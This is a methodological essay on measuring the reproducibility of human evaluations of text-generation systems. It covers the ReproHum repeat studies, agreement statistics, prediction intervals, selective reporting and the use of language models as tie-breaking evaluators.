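| Program right | 42 | 40 | 35 |
| Neither, or undecided | 7 | 15 | 6 |

The new evaluators came closer to the original on two of the three counts. The mean CV* of the three is 16 for the new evaluators and 36 for the original evaluators. For E2E, the new evaluators' figure is higher, at 13 compared with 8.

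The gap in kappa is unlikely to be due to chance in which cases were chosen. With 100 cases, rough 95 per cent intervals run from about 0 to 0.3 for the original evaluators and from 0.4 to 0.7 for the new ones. Missing answers explain only a little of the gap. The original evaluators' combined answers cover 93 cases, so even if the other seven had all matched, agreement would have risen only from 50 to 57 per cent. Huidrom and colleagues suggest that more precise instructions and more training would have reduced the variation overall. They add that written guidelines would have helped even the original evaluators, who had to remember an understanding they had worked out as they went along.

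Agreement within a pair of evaluators is also a poor basis for a ceiling here, because the two new evaluators differed greatly in how freely they used the error categories, which partly explains their low alphas. One marked 116 sources of error on WebNLG and the other 9. On E2E they marked 151 and 28. The counts in Dušek and Kasner's second round were much closer, at 93 and 76 on WebNLG and 85 and 95 on E2E.

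The low agreement on WebNLG also affects the study's main finding for that collection, that the reference was right slightly more often than the program. Huidrom and colleagues count this finding as confirmed in all the repeats. The new evaluators did judge the reference right more often, by 59 cases to 35, but the original evaluators, in their second round, judged the program right more often, by 40 to 38.

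## What to report when the measures disagree

A repeat can look good on one measure and bad on another. In 2024, Belz and Thomson found this for several evaluations and concluded that each type of measure covers a different aspect of reproducibility. The measures are also relevant to different claims, as the example of the three programs that summarise council minutes shows.

| Question | Measure | A claim that depends on it |
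|---|---|---|
| Is the score the same? | CV*, difference in points | 12 per cent of A's claims contain an error |
| Is the spacing the same? | r | A and B are close, and C is far behind |
| Is the order the same? | ρ, τ, P | A writes more fluently than B |
| Are the judgments on individual items the same? | Kappa, alpha | These six claims are wrong |

None of these measures tests whether A beats B by a given amount. The correlation r, for example, does not change if every gap shrinks by the same factor. In Puduppully and Lapata's evaluation, their new program averaged 0.27 contradicted facts per sentence, significantly fewer than two rival programs, which averaged 0.91 and 0.67. Belz and Thomson give an r of 0.96 between the original and the first repeat. But in that repeat the new program's count rose to 1.53, its lead over each rival shrank by over 40 per cent, and neither lead was significant.

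Other sciences have the same problem. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025) attribute the number of measures to "a multitude of questions" in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*. In *The Quantification of Replicability*, Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026) cite a project in which Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures to one set of social science studies. The share of successful replications ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent, depending on the measure. A team that picks its measure after seeing the results can therefore strongly influence whether it reports a successful replication.

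### Two evaluations with almost the same CV*

August and colleagues had two people rate the fluency of definitions from 1 to 4, and teams in Tilburg and Groningen repeated the evaluation.

| | SVM | GeDi | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.71 | 3.20 | 2.33 |
| Tilburg | 3.12 | 2.57 | 2.28 |
| Groningen | 3.02 | 2.40 | 1.81 |
| CV* over the three studies | 19.96 | 29.90 | 30.76 |

The mean CV* is 26.87, in the medium band, because both repeats gave all three programs lower scores. All three studies ranked the programs in the same order, so ρ and P are both 1. GeDi's lead over DExperts shrank from 0.87 points in the original to 0.29 in the Tilburg repeat, but r between those two studies is 0.95.

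The original paper claimed that SVM's definitions were significantly more fluent than those of the other programs and close to "Very" fluent, the top of the scale. Li and colleagues, the Groningen team, confirmed the advantage over the other programs but not the high rating.

The evaluation of texts about news headlines by Gabriel and colleagues has a study-level CV* of 27.65, which is almost the same. Belz gives these values for its two criteria:

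| | Overall quality | Social acceptability | Whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CV* | 44.83 | 10.46 | 27.65 |
| r | −0.97 | 0.58 | not applicable |
| ρ | −1 | 0.87 | not applicable |
| P | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 |

On overall quality, the repeat reproduced neither the scores nor the order of the programs. When there are two studies, CV* can be converted back into the ratio between their scores. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the higher score was 1.6 times the lower for the first program, 1.8 times for the second and 1.4 times for the third. Belz's table contains only the coefficients, so it doesn't show whether the repeat's scores were higher or lower, or how far apart the programs were.

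The three programs scored almost the same on acceptability in the original evaluation. The evaluators found 75.30 per cent of one program's texts acceptable and 74.66 per cent for each of the other two, a difference of little more than one text out of 196. The repeat gave 68.67, 68.31 and 65.30 per cent. P is 2 of 3 because the repeat separated the two tied programs, but with such small gaps it could easily have been 0 of 3 or 3 of 3. The clearer result is that all three scores fell by 6 to 9 points.

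The study-level averages show none of this. P combines a complete reversal on quality with an acceptability ranking that meant little in the first place. By the study-level CV* alone, this evaluation would seem as reproducible as the fluency evaluation, although the fluency repeats kept every ranking and the headline repeat reversed the whole quality ranking.

### Close scores in the wrong order

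Belz and colleagues remark in the 2025 report that they have seen excellent correlations with a mediocre CV* several times. They have never seen an excellent study-level CV* with terrible correlations and P, "as one would expect". But even small changes in scores can reorder the systems if the gaps between the systems are smaller than those changes.

Suppose three systems score 3.50, 3.52 and 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the repeat gives them 3.54, 3.52 and 3.50. The first and third scores each change by 0.04 points, giving each a CV* of 1.58, and the second does not change. The mean CV* is 1.06, as low as the best result in the shared tasks, but r and ρ are −1 and P is 0.

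With the same average score, three evenly spaced systems could be further apart, by up to 0.19 points, and still have a mean CV* of 10 or less after completely reversing their order. Many papers claim improvements of that size.

The 2023 shared task came close to producing a real example. Lin and colleagues (2022) compared four programs that summarise Chinese customer-service conversations, with separate summaries for the customer and the agent. Evaluators rated each sentence from 0 to 2. Belz and Thomson report a mean CV* of 2.83 for non-redundancy, the best that year, but Ito and colleagues, who ran the second repeat, could not confirm that Lin's new method made summaries less redundant or more fluent.

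For the fluency of the agent summaries, the four values of CV* average 10.46, and r between the original and the first repeat is −0.73. For the overall score of the customer summaries, CV* averages 4.5 and r is 0.11. These correlations are weak evidence because each comes from only four systems. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, r would be −0.73 or lower about 14 per cent of the time. Most of the other correlations in the study are above 0.9. So the remark holds for whole studies, as Belz and colleagues worded it, but not for every comparison within them.

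Gu and colleagues' two summarisers are another partial exception. The repeat that kept the summarisers in their original order had a mean CV* of 43.46 with the original, while the repeat that reversed the order had a lower CV* of 23.25.

The combination is rare partly because most evaluations include a human text or a weak baseline, which spreads out the scores. In Castro Ferreira and colleagues' evaluation of clarity, CV* is 3.44, r is 0.78, and 12 of 15 pairs keep their order. Removing the human-written texts leaves the five programs a researcher would want to compare. CV* then improves slightly to 3.20, but r falls to 0.53 and only 7 of 10 pairs keep their order.

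### When to call a reversal a tie

If the original paper claimed that the system that scored 3.54 was the best, the repeat is evidence against that claim. Whether the two studies also agree that the systems are equally good depends on the smallest difference that matters and on how precisely each study measured the differences.

Alongi and colleagues recommend setting a threshold for practical relevance and reporting the probability that an effect exceeds it, instead of a verdict of success or failure. Their model treats the studies as samples from a common population and estimates the effect they share. In two invented pairs of studies, the probability that the shared effect exceeds the threshold is nearly the same, 0.81 and 0.80, although the individual studies have probabilities of 1.0 and 0.50 in the first pair and 0.88 and 0.83 in the second. The strength of the evidence for a claim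 therefore doesn't show how well the studies agree, and a report should give both.

A team with individual ratings can use a simpler version. Suppose it decides in advance that differences under 0.2 points do not matter. Two systems rewrite the same 300 texts, and the difference between their ratings for a text has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the standard error of the mean difference is 1/√300, or 0.058. A lead of 0.04 then has a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.15, which lies within the 0.2-point margin. If the interval for every pair in both studies lies within the margin, the systems are tied and the repeat has reproduced the tie. The team should then report that no pair exceeded the margin, because readers could take a P of 0 to mean that the studies contradict each other.

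With only 30 texts, the interval would run from about −0.33 to 0.41. The team could not then distinguish a tie from a difference that matters, and should call the order unresolved. The order of the acceptability scores for the headline texts is probably also unresolved, because if each percentage is based on 196 independent judgments, the interval for a difference extends almost 9 percentage points either way.

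### An order for the report

1. State the original claim in the paper's own terms. Before collecting any ratings, decide which results to compare and how large a difference matters.
2. Show the scores of every system from every study side by side, with the limits of the scale, the numbers of items and evaluators, and whatever changed between studies.
3. Give the measure that bears on the claim, with its uncertainty, and say whether the claim holds.
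4. Give the other measures for each criterion separately, including those that point the other way.

ReproHum's common procedure already requires teams to list the original results by type before running the experiment and to present all results side by side. But in 2023 some teams chose different results to reproduce, so the organisers could not compare them and planned a standard set of results for later rounds. Putting the claim first makes it harder to choose results this way and shows readers which measure to look at when several conflict.

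### An example report

The following report on the Groningen repeat uses Li and colleagues' figures. The intervals are calculated from their standard deviations, with the two ratings of each definition counted as one. This makes the intervals too wide, if anything, but they do not account for a change of evaluators.

| | Original | Groningen repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: SVM is more fluent than GeDi and DExperts | Stated | Confirmed |
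| Claim 2: SVM is close to "Very" fluent (4) | Stated | Not confirmed |
| Definitions per program | 100 | 100 |
| Evaluators | An author and a research assistant, with training | A PhD student and a linguistics researcher, without training |
| Interface | Two questions per page | One question per page, new examples |
| Mean fluency, SVM (1 to 4) | 3.71 (3.59 to 3.83) | 3.02 (2.80 to 3.24) |
| Mean fluency, GeDi | 3.20 | 2.40 |
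| Mean fluency, DExperts | 2.33 | 1.81 |
| SVM's lead over GeDi | 0.51 (0.27 to 0.75) | 0.62 (0.30 to 0.94) |
| SVM's lead over DExperts | 1.38 (1.18 to 1.58) | 1.21 (0.91 to 1.51) |
| Krippendorff's alpha within the study | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Claim 1 holds because SVM's lead over each program is well above zero in both studies. Claim 2 does not hold because SVM's score in the repeat and Tilburg's score of 3.12 are both closer to 3 than to 4.

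CV* is 29.09 for SVM, 44.31 for GeDi and 48.45 for DExperts, with a mean of 40.62. All three pairs of systems kept their order, so ρ and P are both 1. The value of r is 0.99, but three systems are too few for ρ or r to be reliable. The team did not have the original ratings, so it could not compare the judgments on individual definitions.

Li and colleagues suggest that their evaluators' uncertainty about what "fluency" covered may explain both the lower scores and the lower alpha. One evaluator had counted factual errors as part of fluency. A report should include such comments from evaluators.

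### Errors to look for

Several errors in published comparisons would be easy to miss without the scores or the original data:

- A wrong original score. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2022) reported that 76 per cent of one program's story continuations were plausible, but a repeat team recalculated the figure as 60. The other repeat found 64 per cent. CV* between that repeat and the original is 6.4 with the corrected score and 17.1 with the published one.
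- Swapped systems. Lux and Vu (2022) compared a new method with a baseline in two speech programs. The correlation between the original and the first repeat was 0.001, but it rose to 0.989 when the repeat team swapped the two programs' labels. Belz and Thomson think a mix-up of audio files is likely but don't know what happened. The mean CV* over three studies is 41.08 without the swap and 14.55 with it, and the 2025 overview lists only the lower value. Because the better agreement is the main reason for the correction, a report should give both figures.
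- A correlation that depends on a few systems. Kasner and Dušek's redundancy counts have an r of 0.99 with the repeat, despite a mean CV* of 149.72. Two of the six systems produced nearly all the redundancies. Among the other four, r is only 0.10.
- Test results calculated from different units. For SVM's lead over GeDi, t is 5.99 in the original and 4.42 in the Groningen repeat. The original value fits 200 individual ratings per program, and the repeat's fits 100 averages. Calculated from individual ratings in both studies, t would be about 5.9 and 5.4.
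- An undefined choice among evaluators. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, all three evaluators rated the first ten items, but the original team kept only the scores of the "most experienced" one, without saying what kind of experience it meant. The repeat teams tried each evaluator in turn, and the rankings changed with the choice.
- A wrong scale. Belz describes the fluency ratings as being on a 5-point scale, but the evaluators rated from 1 to 4. CV* is not affected, because both scales start at 1. The difference as a share of the scale is, and for the Tilburg repeat it would be 10.6 per cent instead of 14.1.
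- A correlation rounded up to 1. The shared-task organisers print 0.99 for any r that would round up to 1 without being perfect, so that readers do not mistake a near-perfect correlation for an exact one.

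## What one or two repeats can and cannot show

An original study and its repeat each use a small sample of the people who could have judged the texts, and other people would have given somewhat different scores. If a system scores 4.4 in one study and 3.8 in the other, we can't tell from the difference which score is closer to the truth.

### How far apart two faithful studies can be

Suppose five evaluators each give a system 24 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, for 120 in total, and a repeat team of five new people of the same kind does the same. Assume that each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 around that person's own average, and that these averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, because some are stricter than others.

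If we ignore which evaluator gave each rating and treat all 120 ratings as independent, the variance of a study's mean is 1.2²/120 = 0.012. The difference between two studies has twice that variance, so 95 per cent of the differences lie within 1.96 × √0.024 = 0.30 points of zero.

This range is too narrow, because a strict evaluator lowers 24 ratings at once. Including the variation between evaluators adds 0.5²/5 = 0.050 to the variance of each mean, bringing it to 0.062. The range is then 1.96 × √(2 × 0.062) = 0.69 points. A team that judged faithful repeats by the narrower range would wrongly reject 39 per cent of them.

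| Evaluators per study | Ratings per study | 95% range of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 170 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 120 | 0.43 |
| 60 | 120 | 0.35 |

The first row uses the median numbers of evaluators and samples that *Illusions of the Gold Standard* found in recent papers, with one rating per sample. Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same five people hardly narrows the range, but spreading the original 120 ratings over 20 people narrows it a lot.

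The readability evaluation by Yao and colleagues also had five evaluators and about 120 items per system, and their program's score fell by 0.86 in Braun's repeat, which is outside the range of 0.69. But if the evaluators' averages had a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range would be 0.92 and the fall would be within it. To settle this, a team needs each evaluator's ratings, not just the means.

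When the same people rate both systems, one system's lead over the other varies less between studies than either score does, because the evaluators' strictness affects both scores equally and cancels out. With 120 ratings per system, the leads in two faithful studies would then differ by up to 0.43 points, compared with 0.98 if different people rated each system. This assumes that evaluators differ only in strictness, not in which system they prefer.

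### Two scores against one

When two equally large studies give scores of 4.4 and 3.8, the best estimate of the true score is the midpoint, 4.1. In the example above, the 95 per cent interval for this estimate runs from about 3.75 to 4.45. Both scores fall inside it, so either could be the true score.

When two studies disagree, a third score close to one of them does not show that the other study went wrong, because three faithful studies seldom give evenly spaced scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the larger of the two gaps between neighbouring scores is at least three times the smaller in 46 per cent of trios, and these will look like two studies that agree and one outlier. Both repeats will also score below the original one time in three by chance, because each study is equally likely to have the highest score.

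Some gaps are too large to come from chance differences in how strict the evaluators are. Feng and colleagues had four people rate meeting summaries from 1 to 5. The human-written summaries scored 4.70 in the original, 4.60 in one repeat and 2.40 in the other. Because the gap is more than two points on a five-point scale, the evaluators in the low-scoring repeat probably understood the task differently, though we can't tell how from the scores.

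### Statistics from other fields

Other sciences have many ways to compare an original result with a replication. Heyard and colleagues found 50 of them in 49 large replication projects and 95 methodological papers. *How best to quantify replication success?* (Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2021) compared several in simulations with different amounts of publication bias, and none performed best under all conditions.

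Of the 49 projects, 32 checked whether both studies found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. If the true effect is small enough that each study has a one in three chance of a significant result, two out of three faithful repeats of a significant original will fail this test.

#### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is the range in which the repeat's result should fall if only sampling error separates it from the original. Patil, Peng and Leek proposed it as a criterion for replications in 2016. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, give a formula for means that also works when the two studies differ in size:

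M₁ ± t × √(s₁²/N₁ + s₁²/N₂)

M₁, s₁ and N₁ are the mean, standard deviation and sample size of the original, N₂ is the sample size of the repeat, and t is the critical value for N₁ − 1 degrees of freedom. For example, if the original has 50 people, a mean of 98.59 and a standard deviation of 14.76, the mean of a repeat with 100 people should lie within 5.14 of the original mean. A team can calculate this range before it collects data for the repeat.

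Spence and Stanley tested the formula on 50,000 simulated pairs of studies with these sample sizes, and the prediction interval contained 95.2 per cent of the repeat means. A 95 per cent confidence interval around the original mean contained only 89.7 per cent, because it allows for sampling error in the original but not in the repeat. When the two studies were the same size, it contained about 83 per cent.

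In a human evaluation, the sample that matters is usually the evaluators, so we can apply the formula by treating each evaluator's average as one observation. In the example with five evaluators, s₁ is about 0.56 and t is 2.78, so the interval extends 0.98 points either side of the original score. This is wider than 0.69 because the team estimates the spread between evaluators from only five people. The fall of 0.86 in Yao and colleagues' readability score would lie inside this interval.

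With two evaluators, as in August and colleagues' fluency evaluation, t is 12.7 and the interval would normally cover the whole scale. If we instead treat the 100 definitions as the sample and ignore the evaluators, the interval for their SVM program runs from 3.54 to 3.88. The repeats gave 3.12 and 3.02, so chance variation between definitions cannot explain the fall, but a change of evaluators could.

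The criterion is lenient towards weak studies. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, point out that the more uncertain an original finding is, the harder it is for a replication to contradict it. A result from two evaluators would be so uncertain that a repeat could hardly fail. Even with this leniency, only 56 of their 97 positive effects passed.

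#### Small telescopes

Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) counts that uncertainty against the original. The name compares a small study with a telescope too weak to have seen what its owner claims to have seen. The method has two steps:

1. Find the effect that the original study had only a 33 per cent chance of detecting.
2. Test whether the effect in the repeat is significantly smaller than that.

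Suppose the same five evaluators rate 120 texts from each of two systems. The standard error of the lead is 1.2 × √(2/120) = 0.155, so the measured lead has to exceed 0.30 to be significant. If the true lead were 0.24, this would happen a third of the time. In a repeat of the same size, the measured lead is significantly smaller than 0.24 only if it is below −0.02, so the systems have to swap order. Even if the systems are equally good, the repeat's lead falls below −0.02 only 45 per cent of the time.

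Simonsohn therefore recommends 2.5 times the original sample, which gives the repeat about an 80 per cent chance of detecting that there is no such effect. *A direct replication and extension of Popp and Serra (2016, experiment 1)*, a repeat of a memory experiment, followed this rule by raising the number of participants from 36 to 90. In the example, 300 ratings per system would raise the cut-off from −0.02 to 0.07. ReproHum's repeats generally keep the original number of items, so a small lead in one of them is often weak evidence in either direction. Pooling two repeats of the original size would give a 69 per cent chance of detecting that there is no lead.

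#### Tests of the difference

One can also test whether two studies differ by more than chance would explain. Replication projects often use the Q-test, which Schauer and Hedges have shown to be related to the prediction interval. In the example with five evaluators, the test finds a difference only if the scores are more than 0.69 apart. If something in the repeat shifted the scores by half a point, the test would detect it only 29 per cent of the time. It would detect a full-point shift 80 per cent of the time.

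With one repeat, the chance of detecting a shift of half a point is 29 per cent. Comparing the original with the mean of two repeats raises it to 37 per cent. An unlimited number of repeats would raise it only to 52 per cent, because the original score would be as uncertain as before. Hedges and Schauer argue more generally that one replication is seldom enough for a clear test. The Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies once each, likewise wrote that it had established none of the effects as true, as Lakens recounts in the textbook chapter *Replication Studies*.

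A non-significant difference also does not show that two studies agree. To show agreement, a team needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is reliably smaller than a chosen margin. The correspondence test, which Heyard and colleagues list among the newer methods, combines a difference test with an equivalence test and has four possible results: difference, trivial difference, equivalence and indeterminacy. With five evaluators per study and a margin of half a point, even two identical scores give "indeterminacy", because the 90 per cent interval for the difference extends 0.58 points either way. With 20 evaluators per study, scores within about 0.13 points of each other would count as equivalent.

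### The original as a claim or as one measurement

Prediction intervals and small telescopes use the repeat to test the original result. QRA treats the two as equal measurements of one quantity, so CV* is the same whichever study came first. SVM's fluency scores of 3.71, 3.12 and 3.02 give a CV* of 19.96 in any order. But if the original score had been 3.02, August and colleagues would not have written that SVM's definitions were close to "Very" fluent, and the repeats would have looked like improvements.

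Heyard and colleagues include QRA among their 50 metrics and say it assesses how precise a measured quantity is after several measurements. This is useful to someone choosing an evaluation method, who wants to know how much its scores vary between laboratories. But someone deciding whether to believe a paper needs to know whether the repeats support its claim.

CV* also gives every study the same weight, whether it had three evaluators or 180. A meta-analysis, which nine of the 49 projects used, would give more weight to the more precise studies. But neither method allows for the possibility that the authors published the original result because it was high. Spence and Stanley note that researchers have largely ignored combined estimates from an original and its replication because they assume that the original is inflated. A team can show how much the original changes the average by reporting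 it with and without that result. For SVM, the average is 3.28 with the original and 3.07 without it.

### Selective reporting

If originals and repeats were interchangeable, about half of the repeats that differed would be worse than the original. In the survey of 513 pairs of scores, 60 per cent of the repeats that differed were worse. Belz takes this as a sign that authors tend to cherry-pick their better results.

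About 440 pairs differed. Chance would be unlikely to produce such an imbalance in that many independent pairs, but many of them come from the same papers, which weakens the evidence. There are also innocent explanations. For example, a repeat team that rebuilds a system from an incomplete description is more likely to make it worse than better. Nearly all the scores came from automatic metrics, so the 60 per cent figure is weak evidence about human evaluations.

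Publishing only significant results can inflate the published effects even when every researcher is honest and makes no mistakes. Suppose many teams compare a new program with a rival, using the evaluation above with 120 ratings per system, and the true lead is 0.24 points. A third of the teams get a significant result. If only these teams publish, the published leads average about 0.41 points, and faithful repeats will find an average lead of 0.24, about 40 per cent smaller.

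Ratings tend to fall when other people repeat a human evaluation. The shared-task reports give scores for seven repeats of five evaluations with direct ratings: readability (Yao and colleagues), meaning preservation (Reif and colleagues), clarity (Castro Ferreira and colleagues), fluency (August and colleagues) and informativeness (Feng and colleagues). In 33 of the 35 comparisons with the original, the system's score went down. It went up once, by 0.02, and stayed the same once. Li and colleagues also found lower scores in an earlier repeat of a different evaluation, but the comparative conclusions held.

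More lenient original evaluators are a likelier cause of this general fall than cherry-picking. For example, one of the two people who rated fluency for August and colleagues was an author of the paper. Cherry-picking is a poor explanation because scores for the human-written reference texts fell too, and researchers have no reason to select results that favour those. The new program's lead over its nearest rival also did not shrink in the readability evaluation (0.63 in the original, 0.71 in the repeat) or in the fluency evaluation (0.51, then 0.55 and 0.62).

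Selection would show up more clearly in the leads, which do sometimes shrink. Puduppully and Lapata's program lost over 40 per cent of its lead on contradicted facts in the first repeat. But when *ReproHum #0927-3* (González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues, 2024) repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison of a text-generating program with four others, evaluators preferred the program more often than in the original in three of the four fluency comparisons.

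### When the repeat is not the same experiment

The calculations above assume that the repeat team changed only the evaluators. In practice, teams have to change more. Li and colleagues could not obtain the original instructions for rating fluency. They had screenshots only from another task, rating how complex the definitions were, so they wrote new examples. They could not access the original platform, LabintheWild, so they rebuilt the form on another one. They did not train their evaluators, because the paper did not specify what the original training involved. The scores fell, but no statistic can show how much of the fall came from the new form, the new examples, the lack of training or the absence of an author.

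Project rules can also force changes. Liu and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and required evaluators to have at least 1,000 approved tasks. ReproHum did not allow that site, so González-Corbelle and colleagues used a similar one, Prolific. They required more than 200 earlier submissions and admitted people from Britain and Australia as well as the United States and Canada. Prolific could not manage 960 separate comparisons as a batch, so they grouped the comparisons into 30 questionnaires of 32.

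Sometimes the original score is in doubt. Two teams repeated the ranking of fact-checking explanations by Atanasova and colleagues, and also recalculated the original scores from the raw responses. According to Belz and Thomson, neither team's recalculated scores matched the published ones or the other team's. González-Corbelle and colleagues report that in ReproHum's first round, teams corrected the same kinds of errors in different ways and got different results.

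In the first round, the project team tried to make each repeat as similar as possible to the original and to clear up every uncertainty. They dropped this approach as infeasible for the second round, reasoning that an evaluation should be robust to minor differences anyway. When a detail was unclear, the laboratories proposed a solution, the project team moderated it, and both laboratories repeating the experiment used the agreed version.

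Agreeing on details makes the two repeats easier to compare but less independent. If an agreed detail differs from what the original researchers did, it can push both repeats in the same direction. Liu and colleagues' fluency comparison may be an example. The two repeats correlate with the original at −0.36 and 0.07, but with each other at 0.75. In both repeats, evaluators called fewer pairs a tie than in the original. The original may have been unusual, or the repeats may have shared a change that discouraged ties. Counting the repeats as two independent results against one would assume the first explanation.

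Teams that repeat evaluations in future will face the same gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 details that a repeat would need, such as the number of evaluators, their instructions and their pay. The median paper gave seven, and only five papers gave more than 13. About half included the guidelines for evaluators, and 23 per cent did not state how many evaluators there were. Only 9 per cent reported any statistical measures, and none had used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The coders gave credit for even incomplete information, so the real gaps are probably larger.

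### Language models as a further evaluator

When human studies conflict, researchers can look for another source of judgments, and in 2025 Belz and colleagues tried language models. They gave the models the original instructions with minimal changes, described the rating scale in words, and used as many different models as the original study had evaluators per item. They combined the answers as the original researchers had. If they could not extract an answer even after adjusting their search patterns, they assigned a random one.

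The idea came from Huidrom and Belz, who had compared models with conflicting human studies in five sets of experiments. In each set, models of many types and sizes tended to agree strongly with one human study and disagree with the other.

| Evaluation | Models compared with | Mean CV* | r | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, factual truth, both must find an error | Original | 24.42 | 0.98 | 3 of 3 |
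| | Repeat | 53.13 | −0.16 | 1 of 3 |
| August, factual truth, one is enough | Original | 35.18 | 0.99 | 3 of 3 |
| | Repeat | 13.41 | undefined | 0 of 3 |
| Reif, meaning | Original | 34.17 | 0.70 | 10 of 15 |
| | Repeat | 16.13 | 0.33 | 9 of 15 |

For August and colleagues' definitions, the models put the three programs in the original order under both counting rules. Belz and colleagues conclude that the original is more likely than the repeat to be close to the truth. Under the strict rule, the models found errors in 25, 35 and 85 per cent of the definitions, which supports this. Under the looser rule, they found errors in 68, 75 and 98 per cent. These rates are on average closer to the repeat, which had 78 per cent for every program, than to the original. Belz and colleagues call the repeat's agreement with the models very poor, but that applies only to the order of the programs, not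 to the share of definitions that contain an error.

The result for Reif and colleagues' rewritten sentences is inconclusive. The models' scores correlate better with the original but are closer in size to the repeat. Paraphrase, the system that fell from first place to last, came second in the models' scores. Belz and colleagues suggest that perhaps neither human study is accurate, and plan to return to the question when a second repeat is complete.

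They regard a third conflict, over Gu and colleagues' two summarising programs, as settled, because the models gave the better average rank to the same program as the original study and one of the two repeats. But the models' average ranks were 1.33 and 1.35, and this gap of 0.02 is smaller than in any of the human studies and very weak evidence for either side.

Belz and colleagues stress that a repeat that disagrees with the models was not necessarily careless, since its group of evaluators may have been a statistical outlier. The method also assumes that several agreeing models are more likely to be right than one disagreeing group of people. This would be reasonable if the models made independent errors, but they learn from much of the same text and may share biases. If they do, adding more models helps as little as collecting more ratings from the same five people.

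Dhar and colleagues list several known biases of this kind. Language models that judge texts can favour an answer because of its position or length, and automatic measures can favour texts that resemble the output of their underlying model. The last bias could have helped Paraphrase, whose sentences a language model wrote. However, the judging models gave their highest score to the human writers and their lowest to Zero-shot, another language model, so they did not favour machine-written text in general.

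For factual truth, a better way to settle the conflict is to have a specialist check 50 of SVM's definitions, which would be enough to tell an error rate of 16 per cent from one of 57 per cent. Meaning preservation has no such external check, so any further judgment of it, by people or models, would be another measurement with its own errors.

### Reproducible but wrong

Checking the definitions against what specialists know would test the validity of the evaluation, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Repeating the evaluation does not test this. We can write a system's score in a study as the sum of three parts:

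score = true quality + bias of the design + error of that study

If the repeat copies the design exactly, the first two parts are the same in both studies and cancel out of the difference. CV*, the prediction interval and the Q-test all depend on that difference, so none of them can reveal the bias. Suppose an evaluation form always shows the new program's text first, and people tend to favour what they read first. Every faithful repeat will have the same inflated lead, and a more faithful repeat will match the original more closely.

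The museum's neck ring was weighed twice before it was cleaned, and the two weights agreed perfectly, but both included the dirt and corrosion. Repeated results can also share a software error. Dhar and colleagues cite work by Papi and colleagues on bugs that persist even when results reproduce, since everyone who reuses the code also reuses the error.

Scores can also be consistent but measure the wrong thing. If every evaluator in the three fluency studies had counted factual errors as part of fluency, as one evaluator in Groningen did, agreement could have been high and the scores would have reproduced well, but they would partly have measured accuracy.

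Poor reproducibility, by contrast, limits how accurate a single result can be. In the example with five evaluators, an unbiased study's score can easily be up to 0.49 points from the true average because of sampling error.

To find a bias in the design, a team has to change the design, by swapping the order of the texts, rewording the question, or adding texts whose quality it already knows. ReproHum's looser repeats do some of this unintentionally. August and colleagues' three programs ranked in the same order on fluency when the study was repeated in Groningen with a new platform, new examples and new evaluators, so the ranking probably did not depend on any of these. But the Groningen evaluators answered the same question on the same four-point scale as in the original study, and a bias in the question or the scale would have affected both studies alike.
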